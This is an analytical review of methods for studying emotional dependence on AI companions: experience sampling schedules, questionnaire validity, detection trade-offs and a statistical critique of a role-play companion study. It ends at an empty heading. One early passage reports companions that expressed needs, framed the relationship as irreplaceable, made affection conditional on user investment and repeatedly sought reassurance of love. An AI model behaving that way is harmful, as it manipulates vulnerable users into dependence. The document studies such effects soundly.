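# Experience sampling methods for studying emotional dependence on AI companions

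## What experience sampling is and what it is meant to detect

Experience sampling is a research method in which people answer the same short questions repeatedly during daily life, usually on a phone, about the present moment or the last few hours. Clinical researchers call it ecological momentary assessment and have used it for years to study smoking, drug use, anxiety, eating and sleep, where feelings and behaviour can change considerably between clinic visits. More recently, some researchers have proposed using it to study people who become emotionally dependent on conversational AI. They hope frequent questions could detect dependence as it forms, earlier or more accurately than a questionnaire about the past few months or a record of how long someone chatted.

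An AI companion here means any conversational AI that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, even if it wasn't sold for that. Replika and Character.AI are designed for this, but *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that much emotional support now begins by accident, in general-purpose chatbots. Someone asks for help with a task, mentions a worry, and gets a kind reply. That good experience changes what they think an AI can offer, so next time they are more likely to turn to it and less likely to turn to a friend. Researchers who recruit only from companion apps would miss these people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long trial, therefore asked participants about companionship with general-purpose assistants, dedicated companions, chatbots inside apps and games, and voice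 assistants.

Emotional dependence means a felt need for the AI, with distress when it is unavailable and difficulty cutting back. Onset is the period when a person moves from ordinary use into that state. Users' accounts give some idea of what dependence looks like. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), it often appeared as a growing habit of going to the companion for support, reassurance or help with personal trouble. Users who were used to a certain kind of attention felt hurt when the AI's behaviour changed. One user was sad about venting to an AI at all, because "it feels like I have no one else". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions whose messages expressed needs, presented the relationship as irreplaceable and made affection conditional on how much the user put in. One participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

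Emotional dependence is different from heavy use. A person who spends three hours a day working on a novel with a chatbot may not mind when the service goes down, while someone who chats for twenty minutes at night may be unable to sleep without it. Attachment is closer to dependence but still distinct. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, in which people form a bond with a partner they see as safe and reliable, but many people are attached to friends they can go a month without seeing. Loneliness may precede dependence, follow from it, or play no part. Questionnaires do not always separate these concepts. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), for instance, includes both an item about fear of losing the connection and one about regarding the AI as an emotional companion.

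### How a study runs

According to Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis*, experience sampling suits a question only if at least one of the things under study varies over a fairly short time. Dependence as a settled condition probably does not vary much over a few hours, but the urge to open the app can rise and fall within an hour, and so can the unease of not being able to, or the relief once the reply arrives. A study of onset samples these components of dependence and infers the condition from how they build up.

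Each questionnaire has to be short. In the studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed, fixed-length questionnaires had a median of 13.5 items. Cobb and Gross distinguish questions about the present moment from questions about the time since the last prompt. Answering "How much do you want to talk to the AI right now?" takes almost no recall, but the answer doesn't cover what happened between prompts. "Since the last prompt, did you open the AI for comfort?" covers that time but requires participants to remember the past few hours.

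Then the researchers decide when to ask. Each request to answer is a prompt, and it can arrive in several ways:

- At random times, so that participants cannot prepare for it. In the common semi-random version, the researchers divide the day into blocks of a few hours and the phone sounds at an unpredictable moment in each.
- At fixed times, which makes one day easy to compare with the next. A schedule that never includes midnight will never catch what happens at midnight.
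- After an event, such as a cigarette or a chat with the AI. Either the participant starts the questionnaire or software does it for them.

A daily diary is a related design in which participants report once a day, usually in the evening. It is easier to keep up, but they have to recall the whole day, so some of the memory problem returns.

A chat with an AI companion has a clear beginning and end, which makes it a convenient trigger for a prompt. But prompts triggered by chats miss the distress people feel when the AI is unavailable, which is part of the definition of dependence. If participants have to report the event themselves, event-triggered prompts also depend on their cooperation. Devries, Kenward and Free, in *Preventing smoking relapse using text messages*, analysed a London trial in which 2,915 people trying to quit could text "crave" or "lapse" at any hour and get help by return.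 The system logged each message to the nearest second, but 1,794 participants never sent one, and some smokers who lapsed did so without texting. Devries and colleagues add that some people may have texted well after the event, in which case the timestamp would not show when it happened.

Most researchers choose time-based schedules. Peeters and colleagues examined 162 recent studies in psychology and psychiatry, excluding daily diaries, and found semi-random schedules in 47% of them, fixed times in 30%, random times in 15% and event-triggered prompts in 11%, with some studies combining two. The typical study sent five prompts a day for ten days. When studies set a time limit for answering, it was typically half an hour. Studies of children and teenagers are similar, with medians of four prompts a day and ten days in *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological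 Momentary Assessment*. Daily diaries don't necessarily run much longer. They lasted between 6 and 30 days in the studies of young people's physical activity covered by *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research Among Adolescents*.

Five prompts a day leave gaps of several hours, so researchers can miss short episodes. *New developments in Experience Sampling Methodology* (Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues, 2025) describes two remedies. In a burst design, a high score triggers several more prompts only minutes apart, so researchers can see how an episode develops. In the other method, participants draw a curve of their mood between two prompts. The drawings showed roughly one positive and one negative peak or dip a day that the ordinary prompts had missed, although they still rely on memory. Bursts also seem to burden participants more and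 to lower the share of prompts they answer.

### Change within a person

Experience sampling is mainly useful for measuring within-person change, which is a person's departure from their own usual level, as opposed to differences between people. The table shows invented data for three users. Each weekly figure is the average of a user's answers that week, on a scale from 0 to 10, to the question "How upset would you be if you could not reach the AI now?"

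| User | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Usual level (average of weeks 1 and 2) | Week 4 minus usual level | Chat per day, all four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 90 minutes |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | +4.5 | 40 minutes |
| C | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40 minutes |

Suppose that over a four-week study, user A's emotional dependence score stays the same, while user B's rises but remains below A's. A questionnaire given only at the end of week 4 would point to A as the person to worry about. Chat records would too, because A chats more than twice as long as anyone else and B's chatting time has not changed. But any change in A happened before the study began, while B is changing now. Researchers can detect this only by comparing B's answers with B's own earlier ones. If *x* is a person's score in a given week and *b* is that person's usual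 level, researchers calculate the departure *d* = *x* − *b* separately for each person.

User C had a bad third week, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the AI, and then went back to normal. C's departure that week (+4) was bigger than B's (+2.5), so anyone who acted on that week's figures would have picked the wrong user.

Answers to a single mood question also contain measurement error. Tuerlinckx and colleagues report two ways of estimating how much of the variation in answers is due to this error. Applied to the same data, one gave 27% and the other 30 to 50%. Averaging 35 answers over a week reduces random error by a factor of about six, provided the errors are independent of one another. The table includes weekly averages for this reason, but they cannot show the day on which something happened.

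### Memory, chat records and prompts

Retrospective surveys and usage logs are two cheaper alternatives to experience sampling. In a retrospective survey, people summarize past weeks or months from memory. A usage log automatically records when and for how long a person chatted, and sometimes the topic.

The evidence against relying on memory comes largely from research on smoking, where a lapse (a cigarette smoked during an attempt to quit) is a definite event with a definite time. In 1997 Saul Shiffman and colleagues compared what quitters later remembered about their lapses with what they had recorded close to the moment. As Devries and colleagues summarise the result, people's recall of when they had first lapsed was off by 17 days on average, over measurement intervals as short as 25 days. This average doesn't show how quickly the error grows with the delay, but it suggests that asking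 people later is an unreliable way to date the start of something. A first lapse should be easy to date, because it interrupts the quitter's count of days without a cigarette. The shift from liking a chatbot to needing it has no such marker, so people probably remember its timing less accurately, though the smoking result can't prove that.

Errors of memory matter more when they are not random. In *Truth and memory*, Wang, Shiffman and colleagues modelled how smokers arrive at the daily cigarette counts they give from memory, and compared those counts with real-time records. Both misremembering and rounding distorted the remembered counts. Smokers who were more dependent on nicotine also remembered smoking more than less dependent smokers with the same recorded count. If users of AI companions misremember their chatting in a similar way, a survey that asks about both chatting and dependence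 will find a link between the two that is partly due to biased recall.

Surveys are still useful. Schwarz (2007) points out that some questions can only be answered from memory, such as whether someone has ever had an episode of back pain and in what year the first one came. The same is true of whether a companion user took up the app after a bereavement or has had an earlier period of dependence, because experience sampling collects no data on anything before the study starts. A survey can also correctly identify a person as dependent now even if it is badly wrong about when the dependence began, and that may be good enough for finding people who need help today.

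Usage logs, by contrast, don't depend on the user's memory, require no effort from the user, and can run for years. A log can show that someone's sessions have moved from the afternoon to three in the morning, but it doesn't record how the person feels, so it can't distinguish a contented novelist from someone who can't sleep. It also covers only one product, while a user may turn to two or three for the same need. Tuerlinckx and colleagues find that mobile sensing, which collects movement, location and device use in the background, has yet to show consistent links with emotions or mental health. Chat records are richer than step counts, especially when they include the text, so this finding may not apply to them, but it does suggest caution about inferring a state of mind from behavioural data.

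Experience sampling records both what people feel and when they feel it. *Ecological momentary assessment* (2008), a review of the method in clinical psychology, argues that summaries from memory suffer from recall bias and are poorly suited to showing how behaviour changes over time and across settings. There is some evidence that the method can show when a transition happens. In *Using Text Messaging Ecological Momentary Assessment to Record Changes in e-Cigarette*, a twelve-week trial, text-message prompts detected people switching between cigarettes and e-cigarettes in near real time, and in finer detail than the surveys did. A growing need for a chatbot is harder to report than such a switch, because people know which product they have just used. Repeated questions may also change what they measure (reactivity), people drop out (attrition), and those who volunteer may differ from those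 who don't (self-selection).

### What detecting onset better would require

To compare how well different methods detect the onset of dependence, researchers need a way to determine who became dependent, and when, that is independent of those methods. If the prompts define dependence, experience sampling is guaranteed to perform best. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2023) treats it as an open question for which purposes momentary reports can count as a gold standard. A plausible standard for dependence would be a monthly clinical interview by someone who has seen neither the prompts nor the logs. These interviews would date onset only to within a month, so researchers could not make more precise claims about how early a method detects it.

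With a standard for deciding who became dependent, the method can be judged on three measures. Sensitivity is the percentage of people who became dependent that the method flagged. The false alarm rate is the percentage of people who did not become dependent that it flagged anyway. Lead time is the time between the flag and the point when dependence was established.

There is a trade-off between detecting dependence early and avoiding false alarms, as the three invented users show. Suppose the interviews establish that B is dependent at the end of week 6, and that A (who was high all along) and C never change status. A rule that raises an alarm at any weekly departure of 3 points or more flags C wrongly in week 3 and B correctly in week 4, with two weeks of lead time. Lowering the threshold to 2 points flags B a week earlier, but still flags C. Requiring two consecutive weeks above 2 points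 removes the false alarm but reduces B's lead time to two weeks again. Any method can look sensitive if it is allowed enough false alarms, so a fair comparison would test the survey, the log and the prompts on the same people at the same false alarm rate, and then compare how many cases each one finds and how early.

False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get, because the onset of dependence is presumably uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 users become dependent within a year (an invented rate), a method with 80% sensitivity detects 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, it produces 95 false alarms, and fewer than a third of its 135 alarms are correct.

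Frequent sampling also raises the risk of false alarms. Tuerlinckx and colleagues describe statistical process control, a technique from factory quality control that estimates a person's normal range from a baseline period and checks each new score against it. If the alarm is set at three standard deviations above the person's average, and scores are independent and normally distributed, a stable person will trigger it about once in 740 scores. Five prompts a day for 90 days produce 450 scores, enough for about 46% of stable people to trigger at least one alarm. Real answers are also often skewed, and each tends to resemble the one before, which violates the assumptions behind this calculation. Researchers can raise the limit or pool several scores, but warnings then come somewhat later.

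The length of studies is an even more basic obstacle. The typical study in the review by Peeters and colleagues analysed data from 123 people over ten days. At the same invented rate of 5% a year, spread evenly, there would be about one onset of dependence for every six such studies. Ten days of prompts can show how need and relief rise and fall around a chat. To observe people becoming dependent, researchers would have to follow many more people for months, or recruit them when the risk is unusually high, such as in the first weeks with a new companion.

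### Ventura and Köbis's proposal

Ventura and Köbis (2024) made the explicit case for bringing the method to human-AI relationships in *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships*, a short position paper for a chatbot workshop in December 2024. They adopt the term "synthetic relationship" for a continuing association in which an AI tool influences a person's thoughts, feelings or actions. In most studies, they argue, a participant meets an AI only once, often in a setting that makes the AI conspicuous, and may behave as they think the experimenter wants. Research on human couples suggests that many important effects in a relationship are subtle and take time to appear.

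Ventura and Köbis want to combine experience sampling with behavioural records and with AI agents that researchers build themselves. The records would cover how often and how long people interact with the AI, and whether they are disclosing emotions or getting help with a task. They expect these records to reveal growing reliance that users "may not consciously report or even be aware of". Prompts during the day would add the accompanying emotions and thoughts, and let researchers follow small shifts in trust, engagement and dependency.

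Ventura and Köbis say that the strength of the method holds even when users do not consciously acknowledge the change. They don't explain how, given that answering a prompt is also a self-report and people cannot report what they haven't noticed. A reasonable explanation is that user B only has to say, thirty-odd times a week, how upsetting it would be to lose access right now, and the researcher can find a trend in the answers that B hasn't noticed. This works as long as B can recognise the feeling in the moment. If B mistakes a craving for company from the AI for ordinary boredom, neither B nor the researcher will see it in the answers, and the log may be the only trace.

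The custom-built AI is meant for testing cause and effect. Outsiders can't control how commercial products behave, and studies of existing users are confounded by whatever drew those users to the product. The AI and the user also adapt to each other, so an observer cannot tell which is changing the other. Economists call this the reflection problem. Ventura and Köbis suggest adjusting the AI's behaviour only at set times, on a randomised schedule that differs between groups. If feelings of dependence rise in each group soon after its own adjustment, and not before, the adjustment is the likely cause.

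The paper is a proposal and has no data. It doesn't specify a prompt schedule, question wording or a threshold for calling someone dependent, so it's unclear how to judge whether the method worked. Using a custom AI also has a drawback for studying onset in particular. People assigned to a laboratory's chatbot didn't come to it by chance while using AI for something else, such as help with a spreadsheet, and they know they will lose access when the study ends. They may hold back for that reason, in which case the study would find little dependence even if the same people would have become dependent on a product they chose themselves.

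## Whether questionnaires capture emotional dependence on AI

Ventura and Köbis left open which questions the prompts should contain. Existing questionnaires are the obvious source. A 2026 review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. Most adapt older scales from research on either human relationships or addiction.

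### Where the scales come from

The Affective Dependence Scale measures dependence on another person. Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) tested its nine items on 762 people: 212 with emotional dependence, 272 with an addiction but no emotional dependence, and 278 from the general population. The scale's two parts measure submission, or giving way to the other person, and craving, an urgent need for that person accompanied by distress.

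For a four-week trial of ChatGPT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, took five craving items and put a chatbot in the place of the person. Participants rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) whether they:

- feel an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot distances itself from them
- would be unable to bear losing access to it
- need it more than other people need theirs
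- always need it to be available
- think they are emotionally dependent on it

None of these items specifies a time period. Participants answered them weekly, but they could have been thinking of that day, that week or their use of the chatbot in general. The average after the first week was only 1.45.

In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the same craving items for 1,589 Chinese school students. Five experts reviewed the wording, and the researchers tested it on adolescents before the survey. Yang and colleagues distinguish affective dependence from addiction and problematic use, which usually also involve loss of control or harm to daily life. Scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with a measure of addiction to short videos, so the scale is probably not just measuring problematic screen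 use in general. The study did not compare scores with problematic AI use or with how much the students used AI.

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes from research on addiction. Its developers drew on the psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder and tested its 11 items on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The items cover lingering thoughts about the chatbot, failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and hiding one's use from family. In the version that Fang and colleagues used, these items have no stated time period either. One is about spending progressively more time on the chatbot, and respondents have to decide for themselves when the increase began. The 2026 review reports that the scale has good test–retest reliability, meaning that people who answer it twice get similar scores. That is useful for measuring a stable trait, but detecting onset also requires evidence that scores change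 when a person does.

Some addiction-type scales specify a period, which can be long. *Problematic Online Dating*, a review of research on dating apps, quotes items that begin "During the last year". Someone whose trouble started last month could give the same answer as someone whose trouble ended months ago.

Other researchers have adapted scales from less closely related subjects. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes a smartphone addiction scale reworded for generative AI. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found adaptations of scales for social media, computers and fast food. They also compared what each study set out to measure with the content of its items. Six studies defined the problem as psychological or emotional dependence, but only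 one of them used items that the reviewers judged to measure it. Four used items about addictive behaviour, and the sixth could not be classified. A reported link between "emotional dependence" and depression, for example, may therefore be a link between compulsive use and depression.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

If these scales work, people who feel dependent on AI should agree with the items. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. Between June and August 2025, they surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week, recruited through a newsletter for interns and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants described in their own words what AI dependence meant to them, rated whether they were dependent themselves, and answered items from the existing scales. The study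 compared the 74 who agreed "somewhat" or "strongly" that they were dependent with the other 216.

On average, even the group who described themselves as dependent disagreed with the items on the dependence scales. The table gives some of these items in shortened form. A median of 1 means that at least half the group chose the lowest answer.

| Item | Answer range | Median, dependent group | Median, others | Correlation with self-rated dependence |
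|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always need chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Could not bear to lose access | 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Am emotionally dependent on chatbots | 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Uneasy, anxious or upset without access | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Rely too much on chatbots | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Become fully absorbed when using them | 1–4 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match what young people experience as dependence. However, people who felt more dependent tended to score higher, so the items rank people in roughly the right order. The mismatch is in the level of the scores, since someone can feel dependent and still score near the bottom.

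Scores may be low because the scales are poor. "Unbearable emptiness" is strong language, and it's hard to see how a chatbot that replies within seconds could distance itself from anyone. People with a real but moderate need might reject every item. But the original scale was meant to detect a pathological state, and most weekly chatbot users presumably aren't in one, so the low scores may be correct.

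Participants may also have used "dependent" loosely. To avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad, the questionnaire gave the example of people who are "dependent" on glasses to see. Breaking a pair of glasses causes practical problems, but it doesn't usually make people feel abandoned. Since "somewhat agree" was enough to put a participant in the dependent group, that group probably includes people who meant little more than that they use chatbots a lot.

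The dependence may instead have been real but functional, meaning that people needed the AI to get things done. The written answers mostly support this. Participants described using chatbots constantly and for everything, saving time, and letting the chatbots think for them. One had relied on AI completely to pass a maths class, and a programmer felt their coding skills were fading. Only five of the 74 reported using AI for companionship. There were exceptions, including one participant who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious.

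Functional dependence probably explains most of the result, and the glasses example may have encouraged people to count it. But the study can't rule out a problem with the scales, because it included few people who should have scored high on emotional dependence. A better test would give the same items to companion users who have sought help because they can't stop. If they also disagreed with the items, the scales would be at fault.

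Milton and colleagues want future measures to include delegation, fading skills and loss of confidence. This makes sense for dependence in general, but it would make a scale of *emotional* dependence worse. A student who couldn't pass maths without AI would score high, and a researcher looking for people who need a chatbot for comfort would have to separate them from students like this one.

### Loneliness among older users in Guangzhou

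A survey in Guangzhou, China, shows why dependence needs to be measured separately from use. For *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over through community health centres between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used AI in the past three months for company, to share feelings or to seek reassurance. The rest had used it only for practical tasks or not at all.

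Among people with an average number of human contacts, the companionship users scored 1.175 points lower than nonusers on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, after adjustment for health, income, bereavement and other circumstances. The gap was 1.61 points among people with relatively few contacts and 0.67 among people with relatively many. But among users, each additional point of emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness, even after adjustment for how often they used the AI.

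Together, these findings suggest that a user about a point and a half above the average dependence score would be roughly as lonely as a comparable nonuser, though the two estimates come from separate models. Few users scored that high. Researchers who treated companionship use itself as the warning sign would flag a group that was, on average, less lonely than everyone else.

The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether dependence causes loneliness, loneliness causes dependence, or something else causes both. The sample also wasn't random. People who gave up on AI companionship because it didn't help would count as nonusers if they had stopped more than three months earlier, which could make users look better off.

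The dependence measure is also new. Chen and colleagues wrote four items for the study: relying on AI to calm down when upset, feeling unsettled when the usual app is unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit conversations, and struggling to manage emotions without them. Answers were fairly consistent across the items (Cronbach's alpha = 0.85), but Chen and colleagues say this doesn't validate the index and that nobody should use it for diagnosis. Two of the items are about managing difficult emotions. People who are often upset have more occasion to agree with them and may also be lonelier, so general distress could explain part of the link between dependence and loneliness.

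Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, got a different result when they surveyed 666 users of AI companions in China with six items of their own. Dependence correlated only weakly with loneliness (0.19), and had almost no direct link to it once they accounted for how human the AI seemed and how well it met users' psychological needs. The questionnaire's wording could explain the difference, but so could the participants' age and type of use, since most were under 36 and many used the AI for role play or virtual romance. There is no way to tell which explanation is right because neither questionnaire has been validated.

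The milder wording of the Guangzhou items may help in an onset study, which needs scores that can move in both directions. Users there averaged 2.69 out of 5, near the middle of the scale, compared with 1.45 in the ChatGPT trial. Much of this gap could be due to who took part, since everyone in the Guangzhou group had sought companionship.

### Turning scale items into prompts

Researchers can't simply send the existing items to participants' phones five times a day. The item about being unable to bear losing access, for example, concerns a general belief about a hypothetical event, so somebody who disagrees in the morning will almost certainly still disagree in the afternoon. Repeated answers would add very little information, and participants would get tired of the question. Other items, such as having lost interest in activities one used to enjoy, require a comparison with the past. Those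 answers may change over months, but not within a few hours.

A simple way to check an item is to calculate how much of the variation in its answers comes from stable differences between people. This share is *B* / (*B* + *W*), where *B* is the variance between people's averages and *W* is the variance of people's answers around their own averages. For the "could not bear" item, it would probably be close to 1. A useful momentary item should have a lower share, but a low share isn't enough, because careless answers also increase *W*.

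A questionnaire item can sometimes be adapted for experience sampling just by changing the period it covers. *Randomized Controlled Trial of a Mobile Phone Intervention for Improving Adherence*, a trial of a mobile phone programme to help people with alcohol problems keep taking naltrexone, took a question about how strong the craving for alcohol had been at its worst in the past week and asked it every day about the day before. Craving suits this change because it comes and goes. For AI, *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* used a six-item scale that includes feeling an urge to use AI "more and more". Without those last three words, the item describes an urge that a person can report in the moment.

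The table gives five possible items. They are drafts, and nobody has validated this set.

| Component | Draft question | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Urge to chat | How strong is your urge to chat with the AI right now? (0–10) | The six-item scale with the "urge" item |
| Expected distress | How upset would you be if you could not reach the AI for the next few hours? (0–10) | The craving items used by Fang and colleagues |
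| Distress when unable | Since the last prompt, did you want to chat with the AI but find you couldn't? If yes, how upset were you? (0–10) | The item about unavailability by Chen and colleagues |
| Choosing the AI over a person | Since the last prompt, did you want to talk about something personal? If yes, could you have talked to a person, and did you go to the AI instead? | An item by Liu and colleagues about putting the AI before real people |
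| Failed attempt to stop | Since the last prompt, did you try to stop chatting, or to keep yourself from opening the AI? If yes, did you manage it? | The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale |

The question about actual distress is the closest to the definition of dependence, but it will often go unanswered because it applies only when people want the AI and can't reach it. If that happens before one prompt in 20, five prompts a day yield one rating every four days, or two or three in a typical ten-day study. The reason to also include expected distress is that everyone can rate it at every prompt, though people may be bad at predicting how they would feel.

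A question about whether someone chose the AI over a person needs a follow-up about whether anyone was available. Without it, a widower who chats with the AI at midnight because his daughter is asleep would look the same as someone who ignores a friend in the next room. Even when someone was available, a single choice means little, since some things are easier to tell a chatbot. A researcher would look for a rise in the share of times a participant chose the AI over an available person.

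Given Milton and colleagues' findings, each prompt should also ask what the person wanted the AI for. A student who can't reach ChatGPT an hour before a deadline may report distress of 9 out of 10, but this shouldn't count as emotional dependence if the student wanted "help with a task" rather than "comfort or company". Participants soon learn that answering "no" lets them skip the extra questions, so those who answer "no" should get a few neutral questions of about the same length.

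Validation could begin with interviews asking people how they understood each question and whether "urge" meant anything to them. Chen and colleagues recommend such interviews for their own index, along with factor analysis, which shows whether the items measure one thing or several. For momentary items, researchers have to do the factor analysis within people as well as between them. Liu and colleagues found that loss of control and emotional reliance were statistically almost indistinguishable in their one-time survey. The same people reported both, but one could still appear weeks before the other, and the order would matter a great deal for early warning.

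Researchers could then check whether the answers change with real events. When a service goes down, distress should rise among people who depend on it for comfort and stay fairly steady among casual users. Since outages are rare, researchers could also ask volunteers to go without the AI on randomly chosen evenings. Every prompt should include a question about general mood, because an item whose scores rise on any bad day isn't measuring dependence.

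Answers to the items would also have to match a judgement of dependence made without the questionnaires. Sirvent-Ruiz compared people with emotional dependence to people with other addictions, whereas Fang, Yang, Liu and their colleagues tested their AI versions on ordinary users or school students. The monthly clinical interviews proposed earlier would provide that judgement. If the interviewers found someone newly dependent in June, that person's urge and distress ratings should have started rising in April or May, and risen more than the ratings of people who never became dependent.

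## A 14-day experience sampling study of role-play companion users

Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, used experience sampling with people who already had AI companions. They studied role-play companions, where the user chats with a character such as a mentor, a boyfriend or an anime villain. The study comes close to the set-up Ventura and Köbis proposed, with repeated mood reports, a full chat log and a platform that the researchers ran themselves, although it wasn't designed to detect emotional dependence.

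The researchers began by interviewing 16 users. Several said chatting calmed them, but for some the relief didn't last. One participant felt comforted during a chat, then realised they would now rather talk to the character than to people, and felt bad about it. This sounds a lot like the start of emotional dependence, but the sampling study that followed had no question about dependence.

### How the study ran

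For the sampling study, Deng and colleagues recruited 102 adults in Australia who had used role-play companions before, and excluded anyone with a previous medical or psychological diagnosis. Participants used a website built for the study, where they could choose among 500 popular characters.

- On day 0 they filled in questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety.
- On days 1 to 7 they chatted with a character every day. They picked an emoji to show their mood when they first logged in, again after five minutes of chatting, and again after another five.
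- On day 7 they repeated the depression questionnaire.
- On days 8 to 14 they had no sessions and gave no mood ratings. They filled in the depression questionnaire one last time on day 14.

The website also stored the conversations, which came to 17,305 message pairs (a user's message and the character's reply).

The mood prompts were event-triggered, and each day's three ratings fell within about ten minutes of chatting. Each person's 21 ratings are closer to seven snapshots, taken when that person logged in, and contain no information about the rest of the day.

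The depression questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which asks how often eight symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep, have bothered someone over the last two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 24, and *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* gives 10 as the recommended cutoff when screening for major depression.

### Four groups of users

Deng and colleagues divided the participants into four profiles based on the three questionnaires from day 0, using k-means clustering, which groups people with similar scores. In the table, τ (Kendall's tau) shows the direction of a trend, from −1 if every later score is lower than every earlier one to +1 if every later score is higher. *Z* compares a trend with what chance would produce. Values beyond ±1.96 are statistically significant and marked with asterisks.

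| Profile | People | Depression / loneliness / social anxiety on day 0 | Mood from first to third rating (τ) | Depression, days 0 to 7 (*Z*) | Depression, days 7 to 14 (*Z*) | Depression, days 0 to 14 (*Z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | low / low / low | +0.14* | −0.25 | +0.67 | −0.07 |
| Anxiety-dominant | 12 | low / moderate / high | +0.06 | +0.33 | −0.18 | +0.50 |
| Mild distress | 10 | moderate / high / high | +0.28* | −2.66* | +1.05 | −2.10* |
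| Comorbid risk | 23 | high / high / high | +0.09* | −2.08* | +0.76 | −3.33* |

Mood rose during the sessions in all four groups, although the rise in the anxiety-dominant group could easily be chance. The study had no comparison activity, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to the companion. Ten minutes of another activity, such as a crossword, might also have improved mood, and people who log in feeling low have more room to improve.

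Over the seven days, mood declined at some point in all three distressed groups, most clearly in the anxiety-dominant one, and stayed fairly steady in the healthy group. Depression fell in the mild distress and comorbid risk groups during the week of chatting, but Deng and colleagues report that it then rose again in the mild distress group. They conclude that companions can bring short-term relief while "masking longer-term deterioration".

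The last column of the table doesn't support this. The two groups whose depression fell in the first week were both still significantly less depressed on day 14 than on day 0. But the fall isn't good evidence that chatting helped. The algorithm put people in these groups partly because of their depression scores on day 0, and some of them had probably had an unusually bad fortnight. Their scores would tend to fall by the next questionnaire whatever they did in between (regression to the mean).

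Deng and colleagues also report that 44% of participants were in one of the three distressed groups, and infer that vulnerability is common among users of these companions. However, k-means splits any sample into as many groups as the researchers choose. The participants were also volunteers, so the percentage is weak evidence about users in general.

### A decline based on six averages

The main result on mood over the week is that it declined in the anxiety-dominant group from day 1 to day 6 (*Z* = −2.25, *p* = .024). Deng and colleagues tested this with the Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether a series tends to rise or fall. *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from the US national laboratory PNNL, explains that the test compares every value with every later one, and that *S* is the number of rises minus the number of falls.

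The group has one average mood score per day. Six days give 15 pairs, and in 14 of them the later day was worse:

*S* = 1 − 14 = −13

If there is no trend and no two values are equal, the variance of *S* depends only on the number of values, *n*:

Var(*S*) = *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5) / 18 = 6 × 5 × 17 / 18 ≈ 28.3

The formula for *Z* moves *S* one step towards zero and divides by the square root of the variance:

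*Z* = (−13 + 1) / √28.3 ≈ −2.25

So the arithmetic is correct. For ten or fewer values, PNNL recommends looking up the exact probability instead of using *Z*. Six values can be ordered in 720 ways, and 12 of those orders are at least as one-sided as this one, which gives *p* = .017. This result would be slightly stronger than the printed one if the researchers had decided in advance to test days 1 to 6.

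But they also tested many other periods. Their appendix gives results for overlapping windows within the week, which are enough to work out the order of the group's seven daily averages, from best to worst: days 1, 2, 3, 7, 4, 6 and 5. Mood fell every day until day 5, then improved on days 6 and 7. Over the whole week, the trend is no longer significant (*Z* = −1.80, *p* = .071).

The appendix lists 41 windows across the four groups. Only two have a *p* below .05, and both are from the anxiety-dominant group and include the same first five days. More than half of the 41 windows cover three or four days, which is too short to reach significance with this formula even if mood gets worse every day. If the researchers tested every window of five days or more, and each group's daily averages came in random order, the chance of at least one significant trend would be about 7.5% in any one group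 and about 27% across the four.

The real chance of a false alarm is probably higher, because moods on neighbouring days tend to be similar. A deadline or a cold can lower someone's mood for several days in a row. Deng and colleagues chose the Mann-Kendall test partly because they considered it suitable for such autocorrelated data, but PNNL lists independence between measurements as an assumption of the test. Collaud Coen, Andrews and colleagues (2020) make the same point about atmospheric data in *Effects of the prewhitening method, the time granularity, and the time segmentation*. The test requires a series without autocorrelation, so researchers have developed methods to remove it first.

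The group was also small. With 12 people, two or three having a bad week could pull down the group average, and the test doesn't account for this because it uses only the order of the averages. It also ignores the size of the fall, so a drop of 0.05 points a day would give the same *Z* as a drop of half a point. The number of people who got worse compared with their own first days would be more informative, and there are methods for detecting a change in one person's scores. A group average is of limited use for finding the onset of dependence because it doesn't show which person to check on.

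### A rebound with the wrong p-value

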